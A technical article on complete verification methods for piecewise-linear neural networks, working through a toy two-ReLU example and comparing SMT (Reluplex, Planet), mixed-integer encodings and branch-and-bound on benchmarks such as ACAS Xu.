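# Branch-and-bound, SMT and mixed-integer methods for verifying piecewise-linear neural networks: what the benchmarks show

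## What must a complete verifier prove, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove this, and the proof has to come from the network's weights. Verification matters most where a wrong output could do harm, as in aircraft or self-driving cars, and it became more urgent when researchers found that slight changes to an input can flip a network's answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the dedicated tools of the time could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

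Researchers have developed three families of methods for complete verification: SMT solvers, which combine logical case-splitting with arithmetic; mixed-integer programming, which uses general-purpose optimisation software; and branch-and-bound searches written for neural networks. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it.

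### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds constants called biases. Every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns z into max(z, 0). A ReLU has two phases. It is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero.

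As long as no ReLU changes phase, the network is one linear function of its input. The input region therefore divides into flat-sided pieces (polyhedra), and the network computes a different linear function on each, which is why it is called piecewise-linear. Max-pooling layers preserve this structure (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*), but sigmoid and tanh units do not.

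A property pairs a region of inputs with a condition on the outputs. The most common property is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, where the maximum norm ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, the region is a box containing every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ.

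Other properties come from a network's task. The standard examples are the ACAS Xu networks, an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, large enough to be a concern on certified avionics hardware, and 45 networks needing less than 3 MB can replace it. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all, and five outputs that score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Which of the 45 networks it uses depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

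Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The annual verification competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

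### Reducing a property to the sign of one number

Bunel and colleagues reduce all these properties to one canonical form, in which the network has a single output y and the claim to prove is that y is positive everywhere in the input box. For a linear inequality c·out > b, it is enough to add one layer that computes y = c·out − b.

Some properties combine several conditions on the scores. Robustness requires the correct label's score to exceed every other score, so y is the smallest of the differences found by subtracting each other score from the correct label's. The aircraft property above requires only that some other score lie below the one for "clear of conflict", so y is the largest of the differences found by subtracting each other score from that one. Maximum and minimum can both be built from ReLUs, since max(p, q) = p + max(q − p, 0), so the extended network stays piecewise-linear.

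The verifier's question is now whether y can be zero or below anywhere in the box. Write x for the input, zᵢ for the weighted sums in layer i, hᵢ for the values after the ReLUs, and Wᵢ and vᵢ for the layer's weights and biases. In a network of k layers, a counterexample is any solution of this system:

- l ≤ x ≤ u, with h₀ = x (the input lies in the box);
- zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ for i = 1, …, k (the linear layers);
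- hᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0) for i = 1, …, k − 1 (the ReLUs);
- y = zₖ ≤ 0 (the property fails).

If the system has no solution, the property holds. Any lower bound on y above zero proves the property, and any input with y ≤ 0 refutes it, so the verifier doesn't need to compute the exact minimum of y.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of two inputs and two ReLUs, which will serve as the running example here. Both inputs, x1 and x2, range over [−2, 2], and

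a = ReLU(x1 + x2), b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y > −5. (The canonical form would use y + 5 as the output, but the original numbers are easier to follow.) At most one of a and b is positive at any input, so y = −|x1 + x2|. The sum x1 + x2 ranges from −4 to 4. The true minimum of y is therefore −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the property holds with a margin of 1.

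Of the automatic ways to look for such a proof, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network, one layer at a time. The inputs of both ReLUs lie in [−4, 4], so a and b each lie in [0, 4], and y lies in [−8, 0]. These limits are valid, but −8 is too low to prove a bound of −5. The lower limit is loose because interval arithmetic treats a and b separately. It allows both to equal 4, although a = 4 requires x1 + x2 = 4 and b = 4 requires x1 + x2 = −4.

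Interval arithmetic would immediately prove the claim y > −9, and trying one corner would refute y > −3. The hard claims are those that a quickly computed bound can't prove and a quick search can't refute.

An attack is such a search for a counterexample. For example, projected gradient descent repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers y, while keeping it inside the box. An attack can refute a property but never prove one. On the toy network, it would find −4 and stop. Interval arithmetic is an incomplete method, meaning that it can prove some true properties and must otherwise give up.

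SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient attack and then computes incomplete bounds that are tighter than intervals. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. Three stronger tools settled all of them, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 fail. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 failures but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold, so most of the problems it left unsettled were missing a proof rather than a counterexample.

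### Fixing the phases

Complete methods close that gap by reasoning about cases. Their basic tool is the linear program (LP), the problem of minimising a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. LPs are relatively easy because algorithms can solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

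In the system above only the ReLU lines are not linear. But suppose that somebody announces the phase of every ReLU in advance. An active ReLU then contributes h = z and z ≥ 0, an inactive one h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and what remains is an LP. The toy network has four combinations of phases:

| Phase of a | Phase of b | Inputs allowed | y on those inputs | Minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −(x1 + x2) | −4 |
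| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −4 |
| active | active | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four minima lie above −5, which completes the proof.

Verification is hard because the number of rows can grow exponentially. A ReLU needs a case distinction only if it is unstable, meaning that the known bounds on its input do not settle its phase. (If the toy inputs ranged over [1, 2] instead, x1 + x2 would lie between 2 and 4, so a would always be active, b would always be inactive, and a single LP would be enough.) With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations of phases. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

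### What NP-completeness implies

A cleverer method probably couldn't avoid the explosion in general. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would give such an algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

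Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used the violating input as the answer to be checked, without showing that its numbers can be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of ReLU phases, which can be checked by solving one LP.

The other half of the proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (a variable or its negation), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one literal in every clause true. Katz and colleagues had added a small circuit to force each network input close to 0 or 1, but it also lets through the values in between. In Sälzer and Lange's repaired version, every variable becomes an input xᵢ in [0, 1]. Rearranged into canonical form, one of their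 networks computes

y = Σ (½ − |xᵢ − ½|) + Σ max(0, 1 − s),

where the first sum runs over variables and the second over clauses. The number s adds up a clause's literals, with xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. No term is ever negative. The first sum vanishes only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second then vanishes only if every clause contains a true literal. So y reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Since |xᵢ − ½| takes two ReLUs, all this fits in one hidden layer with one output.

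Simplifying the input region does not help either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification stays hard for two-layer networks with one output, for any input region that contains an open set (roughly, a small ball).

These results describe the worst case over all networks and imply little about a particular one. Restricting the problem changes its theoretical complexity, but the new results are not much more useful. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note that a network with d inputs and k layers of width at most w has at most on the order of w^((k−1)d) linear pieces. For fixed d and k this is polynomial in w, so listing the pieces takes polynomial time. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about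 the hardness of 3-SAT, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ pieces. Listing that many is infeasible despite the polynomial bound, yet three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the competition's limit of 116 seconds each.

In practice, difficulty seems to depend largely on how many ReLUs a verifier has to split, which can be far fewer than the total. Katz and colleagues often saw that after their solver split about 10% of the ReLUs, improved bounds settled the phases of all the others. The size of the box also matters, because a larger box loosens the bounds on each ReLU's input, which tends to leave more ReLUs unstable. For one input to one ACAS Xu network, the same solver proved robustness in 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 but needed 14,560 seconds at δ = 0.1.

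The generator for the competition's Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs by rewriting a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the network's function stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe the resulting problems as harder to verify.

Even so, hard instances are not rare. The same report describes 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers, all trained to make such proofs easier. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, failed to finish 2,994 of these checks within 1,000 seconds each. Network size alone does not explain which checks timed out. On the CIFAR-10 image set, when pixels could change by 2/255, the wider of two networks timed out on 14.3% of checks and the narrower on 6.6%. In another pair, trained and tested at 8/255, both networks timed out on 1.3%.

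### How to read a result

Benchmarks count instances, where an instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A run can end in three main ways:

- **Holds**, which many papers write as UNSAT, because the system of constraints for a counterexample is unsatisfiable.
- **Violated**, or SAT. The verifier returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network.
- **Timeout.** The limit expired, and the property may be true or false. Competition tables give a crash or an answer of "unknown" the same score, zero.

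A cactus plot compares tools over many instances. For each tool, the solved instances are sorted from fastest to slowest, and the number solved is plotted against the time allowed per instance. Some papers put time on the horizontal axis and others on the vertical. Suppose tool A solves three instances, in 1, 2 and 50 seconds, and tool B solves four, in 5, 6, 7 and 90 seconds. With a limit of 3 seconds, A leads by two to none. At 10 seconds B leads by three to two, at 60 they are level, and at 100 B leads again. A table reporting only one of these limits would not show these changes. The plot does not show which instances each tool solved, so two tools with the same count may have solved different ones.

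The point where the curves stop also depends on the organisers' time limits. Each ACAS Xu instance gets 116 seconds because 186 instances at that limit fit just inside the six hours that the competition allows for a benchmark. The original runs on these properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

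## How do Reluplex and Planet search for a counterexample?

Reluplex and Planet, which both appeared in 2017, adapt SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving to neural networks. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about real numbers, or some other mathematical domain, has a solution. Its SAT solver makes the formula's either-or choices, and its theory solver checks whether the arithmetic conditions that follow from those choices can all hold at once.

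An unmodified general SMT solver can handle a ReLU network if the user writes each ReLU, with input z and output h, as a choice between its two phases. But the solver may have to work through most of the phase combinations, and Katz and colleagues found this approach practical only for very small networks. Their own tool, Reluplex, delays choosing phases for as long as it can. Planet, the tool Ehlers (2017) presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, instead chooses phases one at a time and tests each partial choice against a linear approximation of the whole network.

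### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a set of equations that express some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the rest. It can change a non-basic variable directly, and the equations then determine the basic ones. When a basic variable is outside its allowed range, simplex looks for a non-basic variable that has room to move in a direction that would help correct it. It swaps the roles of the two variables, a step called a pivot, and then moves the out-of-range variable back into range. If no such non-basic variable exists, the constraints have no solution.

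So simplex tolerates out-of-range values while it works, and Reluplex extends the same tolerance to ReLUs. It stores z and h as two separate variables, which may temporarily violate h = max(z, 0). The search then repeats these steps:

1. Bring every variable into range with ordinary simplex steps. If that is impossible, this branch of the search contains no counterexample.
2. If every ReLU's output now matches its input, stop. The current values are a counterexample.
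3. Otherwise pick a ReLU whose values disagree and repair it, either by setting h to max(z, 0) or by setting z to h. Then return to step 1.

One repair can undo another, so this loop might never end. Reluplex therefore splits any ReLU that it has repaired five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. One branch requires z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0. In the worst case Reluplex splits every ReLU and each branch becomes an ordinary linear program, so the search always finishes.

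Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps on the toy network, where a counterexample to y > −5 needs y ≤ −5:

| Stage | x1 | x2 | Input of a | a | Input of b | b | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is above −5 |
| Simplex steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 | both ReLUs disagree with their inputs |
| Repair of b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | b's input should equal −x1 − x2 |
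| Simplex steps | −2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | a should be 0 |

Reluplex next tries to repair a. Setting a to 0 raises y to −4, and because b cannot exceed 4, simplex has to raise a to 1 again. Setting a's input to 1 instead makes x1 + x2 equal to 1, so b's input falls to −1 while b is still 4. Because no counterexample exists, no repair can satisfy all the constraints, and the repairs continue until one of the ReLUs reaches its fifth and Reluplex splits it.

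Delaying the split can make it unnecessary, as the false claim y > −3 shows. Simplex can reach y = −3 by setting b to 3. A repair then sets b's input to 3, and simplex can satisfy the equations with x1 = −2 and x2 = −1. The input of a is now −3, which is consistent with a = 0, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without choosing any phases.

### Reluplex's relaxation and its bounds

When a property holds, Reluplex has to show that every branch is impossible, and it can close a branch only when the linear constraints alone have no solution. Those constraints are a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. If l is negative and u positive, Bunel and colleagues write Reluplex's relaxation of that ReLU as

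h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u.

On the toy network, u = 4 for both ReLUs, so the relaxation allows a = b = 4 at x1 = x2 = 0. This gives y = −8, the same bound as interval arithmetic. A verifier that uses only this relaxation has to split.

Suppose the verifier splits a. In the inactive branch, a = 0 and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4 and the branch closes. In the active branch, a = x1 + x2 ≥ 0. If the verifier now recomputes the bounds on b, it finds that b's input, −(x1 + x2), cannot be positive, so b = 0, y = −a ≥ −4, and one split is enough. If it keeps b's old upper bound of 4, the relaxation still allows a = b = 4 and y = −8, and a second split, on b, finishes the proof. With b inactive, y = −a ≥ −4. With b active, x1 + x2 must be 0, so y = 0.

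Reluplex tightens bounds during the search, and it can use the property being verified to do so. Each simplex equation expresses a basic variable as a weighted sum of other variables. The smallest and largest values this sum can take within those variables' bounds are valid lower and upper bounds on the basic variable. Once the bounds show whether a ReLU is active or inactive, Reluplex no longer needs to split on it. A positive lower bound on the ReLU's output is enough, because only an active ReLU has a positive output.

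On the toy network, the equation y = −a − b gives a = −y − b. A counterexample needs y ≤ −5, and b is at most 4, so a is at least 5 − 4 = 1 and must be active. By the same argument, b is at least 1 and must also be active. Then x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and −(x1 + x2) ≥ 1, which is a contradiction. With this rule, Reluplex could prove the toy property without any split, even though its relaxation alone could not.

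Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. Katz and colleagues judged that the time was well spent if it removed ReLUs. Reluplex tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and the bounds in all the equations once every few thousand pivots. With these tighter bounds, a few splits could often settle all the remaining ReLUs.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

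Katz and colleagues tested the ten ACAS Xu properties on 171 property-network pairs, 15 fewer than the annual competition now uses. Times and splits in the table are totals over the runs that finished.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Time (seconds) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
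| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 82,882 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | holds on 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: no "clear of conflict" | holds on 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | holds on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 |
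| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | holds on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout on 1 | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | holds on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | holds on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 |

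Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 pairs in about ten days of computing, and property 6 alone took just over two days. For each property, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks, was at most 69, compared with 300 ReLUs in each network. The time per network varied widely, averaging about 5 minutes for property 4 and about 2 hours 40 minutes for property 1 on the networks where Reluplex finished. The size of the input region probably explains part of this variation. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading and confines its distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, allows any angle, any heading and any distance up to 60,760 feet.

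Two of the properties failed. The researchers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the original lookup table on that input, which confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

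Reluplex also checked local robustness around five inputs to one network, at five values of δ. For one of these inputs, it found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed 609 seconds to prove robustness at δ = 0.025. A stronger property requires nearby inputs to produce similar outputs everywhere in the input space, not just around a chosen point. Encoding this property takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could prove it only for small networks.

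To compare Reluplex with existing software, Katz and colleagues wrote eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks. Solving a query meant finding an input at which one output reached a fixed value, and every query had a solution. The time limit was four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under 10 seconds and the other in 93. Among general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it succeeded only where it could avoid case-splitting.

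These results heavily favour Reluplex, but the test was narrow. Every query had a solution, so the comparison measures how quickly a tool finds counterexamples, not its ability to prove that none exist. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which is much slower than Reluplex's rounded arithmetic. The Gurobi encoding used "a very large positive constant" instead of bounds computed from the network, which made its relaxation very loose.

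### Planet's triangle

Planet starts from a tighter relaxation. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces h ≤ u with a sloping line:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these three constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest region that linear constraints on z and h alone can enclose without cutting off part of the ReLU's graph. Reluplex's constant upper bound on h adds a fourth corner at (l, u), so it allows a large output even when the input is very negative. With l = −4 and u = 4, Reluplex's region has three times the area of the triangle.

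The slope is enough to prove the toy property. Both ReLUs have inputs between −4 and 4, so

a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 2 and b ≤ −(x1 + x2)/2 + 2.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, and Planet can stop before choosing any phase. The sloping line works here because it makes each output's upper bound depend on its input, so any change that raises the upper bound on a lowers the upper bound on b by the same amount.

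Bunel and colleagues give −3 and 5 as Planet's refined bounds on y in this example. The lower bound is wrong, since y equals −4 at the input (2, 2). The correct bounds are −4 and 0, because a and b are never negative. Planet still needs no search with these bounds.

Good bounds l and u can settle phases directly, and they also narrow the triangles. Planet first computes bounds by interval arithmetic. It then builds a linear program for the whole network and solves it twice for every node to find the node's smallest and largest possible values. The new bounds give narrower triangles, which can give better bounds, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small. It also includes the constraint that a counterexample must satisfy, such as y ≤ −5, which often tightens the bounds further. This takes a lot of computation, but Planet does it only once, before the search begins.

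Planet also handles max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of several inputs, without translating them into ReLUs. A max-pooling node has one phase per input.

### Planet's search

If the first relaxation does not settle the question, a SAT solver searches over the phases of the nodes, which it represents with true-or-false variables. It must satisfy a growing list of clauses, and a clause is satisfied when at least one of its statements is true. When all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the solver immediately sets the remaining one to true. This step is called unit propagation.

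After each choice of a phase, Planet passes the lower and upper bounds through the network again to see whether they force other phases. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program (LP). Planet calls the LP solver only when no more phases follow, with exact equations for the nodes that have a phase and relaxed constraints for the rest. If the LP has no solution, Planet discards every way of completing the current choices. If the LP has a solution but some nodes still have no phase, the SAT solver chooses a phase for one of them. If every node has a phase, the LP describes the network exactly and its solution is a counterexample.

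Planet uses a successful LP check in two further ways. It uses the LP solver to find a solution in which the undecided ReLUs have small outputs, which often puts many of them on the true ReLU graph. Planet records the phases of those nodes as compatible with the current choices, so it can skip the LP check if the SAT solver picks them later. If some undecided output is still above zero, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet can add a clause requiring this.

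The search is weak at choosing which ReLU to split. Planet leaves the choice to the SAT solver's general rules, and Ehlers named the lack of a rule designed for neural networks as a limitation. Reluplex has a rough rule, which is to split the ReLUs that keep needing repair.

### What learned clauses add

Plain splitting explores a tree. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up one step and tries the other phase. It keeps no record of why the branch failed, such as a conflict clause.

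The claim y > −3 is false for the toy network. If both a and b are active, x1 + x2 must be 0, so y = 0 and a counterexample is impossible. Planet can record this as the clause "a is inactive or b is inactive". As soon as the SAT solver makes a active, unit propagation makes b inactive without solving another LP. The remaining LP then has a solution, such as the input (2, 2).

One clause saves little work with two ReLUs, but suppose the same pair is in a larger network and the solver has chosen phases for 20 unrelated ReLUs before it reaches this conflict. Plain splitting could reach the same conflict again under every other combination of those 20 phases, about a million in all, while the clause prevents all of these repeats.

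For this to work, the clause has to be short. A clause about c ReLUs excludes one in 2ᶜ of all phase combinations, so a clause about two ReLUs excludes a quarter and a clause about 22 excludes about one in four million. The easiest clause to write down lists every phase chosen on the way to the dead end, but it is useless within a single search tree because every later path already differs from the failed one in at least one of those phases.

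Planet shortens its clauses with elastic filtering. It allows some slack in the constraints of each chosen phase, then uses the LP to minimise the total slack. A phase with no slack in the solution did not contribute to the conflict at this stage. Planet makes the constraint with the most slack strict again and repeats the calculation until the LP has no solution. The phases it has made strict are contradictory on their own, and only these go into the clause. Ehlers reports that these clauses were much shorter. The SAT solver also keeps them when it restarts, abandoning its current choices and beginning again in a different order.

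Reluplex uses conflict analysis mainly to decide how far to back up. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the fifth split and doesn't depend on the three after it, Reluplex can undo those three at once. Katz and colleagues left more advanced conflict analysis to future work.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex and Planet lost the benefits of clause learning because of how they split. This is hard to reconcile with Ehlers's description of Planet, in which learned clauses are central. On 60 hard image-classification problems, their own verifier, NeuralSAT, solved 20 more with restarts than without, an increase of 53%. But both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding restarts to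 clause learning, not of clause learning itself.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, the researchers kept the conflicts from one query and reused them in later queries on the same network. This is valid when the later query's input region lies within the earlier one's, because a combination of phases that is impossible in the larger region is also impossible in the smaller one. In one task, which measured how far the pixels of a handwritten digit could change before the network's answer changed, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of solved cases from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where Marabou divided difficult input regions into smaller ones, the average fell from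 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

The gains are modest, and clause length may be one reason, since Elsaleh and colleagues did not shorten their conflicts. In the digit task, they recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but these led to only about eight discarded branches or forced phases.

### Planet's original tests

Ehlers tested Planet on two kinds of network, using a single thread of a 1.6 GHz processor. One was a digit classifier, a simplified version of LeNet with 48 max-pooling nodes and 18 ReLUs. It classified 95.05% of test images correctly.

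The first task was to find an image for which the network scores 2 at least δ higher than every other digit. Planet found one for δ = 20 in under 4½ minutes and one for δ = 30 in about 33 minutes. For δ = 50, it proved in under 5 minutes that no such image exists. At δ = 35, between the solved cases, both Planet and Gurobi ran for four hours without an answer.

Ehlers also tested robustness by checking whether noise could make the network read an image of a 3 as a 4, with the pixels near the border unchanged. When each pixel could change by up to 8% of the intensity range, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that this was impossible. At 12% it timed out after four hours, and its log contained long conflict clauses. Another test allowed noise of any size, as long as it differed by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels. Planet proved robustness to this noise in about 9 minutes. Verifying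 the full LeNet was impractical because a single LP to bound one of its nodes took more than 30 minutes.

The other network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. It had 40 linear nodes, a layer of max-pooling nodes and 21 ReLUs. For each of 100 example situations, Ehlers searched for the largest change to the inputs that left the prediction the same. These searches produced 500 verification problems, each with a one-hour limit. Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi, running the latter two both with and without the linear constraints that Planet had computed for its relaxation.

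Without those constraints, Yices and Gurobi were too slow for practical use. With them, Yices improved but was still slower than Planet, partly because it uses exact arithmetic, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most of the problems. Gurobi's result suggests that the triangle constraints and tightened bounds accounted for much of Planet's advantage. The test could not isolate the value of Planet's search, because Planet spent most of its time solving LPs with GLPK, a free library less optimised than Gurobi.

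## How does a mixed-integer encoding hand the problem to a general solver?

Gurobi's success in Ehlers's tests suggests leaving the whole search to a general solver and focusing on how to describe the network. The description is a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, those variables are all 0 or 1 and record the phases of the unstable ReLUs.

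### Four inequalities and a switch

Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe it with one extra variable, here called p for phase:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·p, h ≤ z − l(1 − p), p ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting p to 0 gives the inactive phase. The third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is never below l.

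Setting p to 1 turns the fourth inequality into h ≤ z. Together with the second, it gives h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. The third inequality is now the redundant one, since it reduces to h ≤ u.

Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough that an inequality has no effect when the switch is in the other position. Here the two constants are −l and u. A stable ReLU needs no switch, because either h = 0 always holds or h = z always holds. Encoding the maximum of several numbers takes one switch per number, and exactly one switch must equal 1. A number can be left out if its upper bound is below another's lower bound.

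The solver then minimises y and stops once it has proved or refuted the property. Bunel and colleagues recommend this over searching for any solution that breaks the property, an approach that produced spurious counterexamples in some of their tests.

### Without whole numbers, the encoding is Planet's triangle

A MIP solver begins by ignoring the whole-number condition and letting p take any value from 0 to 1. What remains is an LP, the root relaxation. For a given z, the encoding now limits h to the smaller of two quantities:

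u·p and z − l + l·p.

The first rises as p grows and the second falls, because l is negative. The limit on h is therefore loosest where the two are equal, at p = (z − l)/(u − l), which always lies between 0 and 1. Substituting this value into u·p gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of Planet's triangle, and h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are the other two sides. So a MIP solver and Planet start from the same relaxation if they are given the same bounds l and u, but they search differently from there.

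### How large a constant can the toy network bear?

The inputs of both toy ReLUs range over [−4, 4]. Suppose a user doesn't work this out and writes l = −M and u = M for some M that is certainly large enough. The sloping sides become

a ≤ (x1 + x2 + M)/2 and b ≤ (−x1 − x2 + M)/2.

Adding them gives a + b ≤ M, so y ≥ −M. The LP reaches this bound at x1 = x2 = 0, with a = b = M/2 and both switches at ½. If 4 ≤ M < 5, the bound proves y > −5 without branching. For larger M, the solver has to branch, setting one switch to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another. Fixing one ReLU's phase gives a bound of −(M + 4)/2, and fixing both gives −4, regardless of M.

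| M | Bound at the root | Bound after one phase | Bound after both phases | LPs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | not needed | not needed | 1 |
| 5.5 | −5.5 | −4.75 | not needed | 3 |
| 10 | −10 | −7 | −4 | 7 |

A loose M wastes little work with two ReLUs, but in a large network it can keep almost every branch open until the solver has fixed most of the phases. Katz and colleagues ran Gurobi under these conditions when they compared it with Reluplex.

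An M that is too small is worse, because it makes the proof invalid. With M = 3, the inequalities restrict x1 + x2 to between −3 and 3, which excludes the corner (2, 2). The solver would then report y > −3.5 as proved, although y = −4 at that corner.

### What the solver adds

The table describes the encoding as written, but a good solver would first simplify the program and tighten its constants, in a step called presolve. On the toy network, presolve could replace 10 by 4, because two inputs of at most 2 add up to at most 4.

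During the search, the solver also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the current fractional solution violates but every solution with whole-number switches satisfies. They tighten the relaxation without a split. Heuristics look for whole-number solutions early, for example by rounding the fractional switches, and in verification such a solution may be a counterexample. The solver chooses the next switch to branch on using general rules that don't take into account the network's layers or how a ReLU affects the output.

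Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, measured the effect of cutting planes. They gave Gurobi 100 robustness problems on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, with 30 minutes for each. Gurobi solved 21 with default settings and none with cutting planes switched off. Switching them off also raised the average gap between the best solution found and the best bound proved from 6% to 126%.

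Verification time also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same encoding on three solvers, using a digit classifier that was unusually easy to verify. The average time per image was 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, 18.9 with the open-source solver Cbc and 35.8 with GLPK. Gurobi reached an answer on every image, while GLPK timed out on almost 4% of them.

### The first encodings

Several groups published MIP encodings in 2017, and they differed mainly in their constants. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single M for the whole network and required only that it be "sufficiently large". (Later papers credit them with the tighter constant max(−l, u) for each ReLU, which their definition does not mention.)

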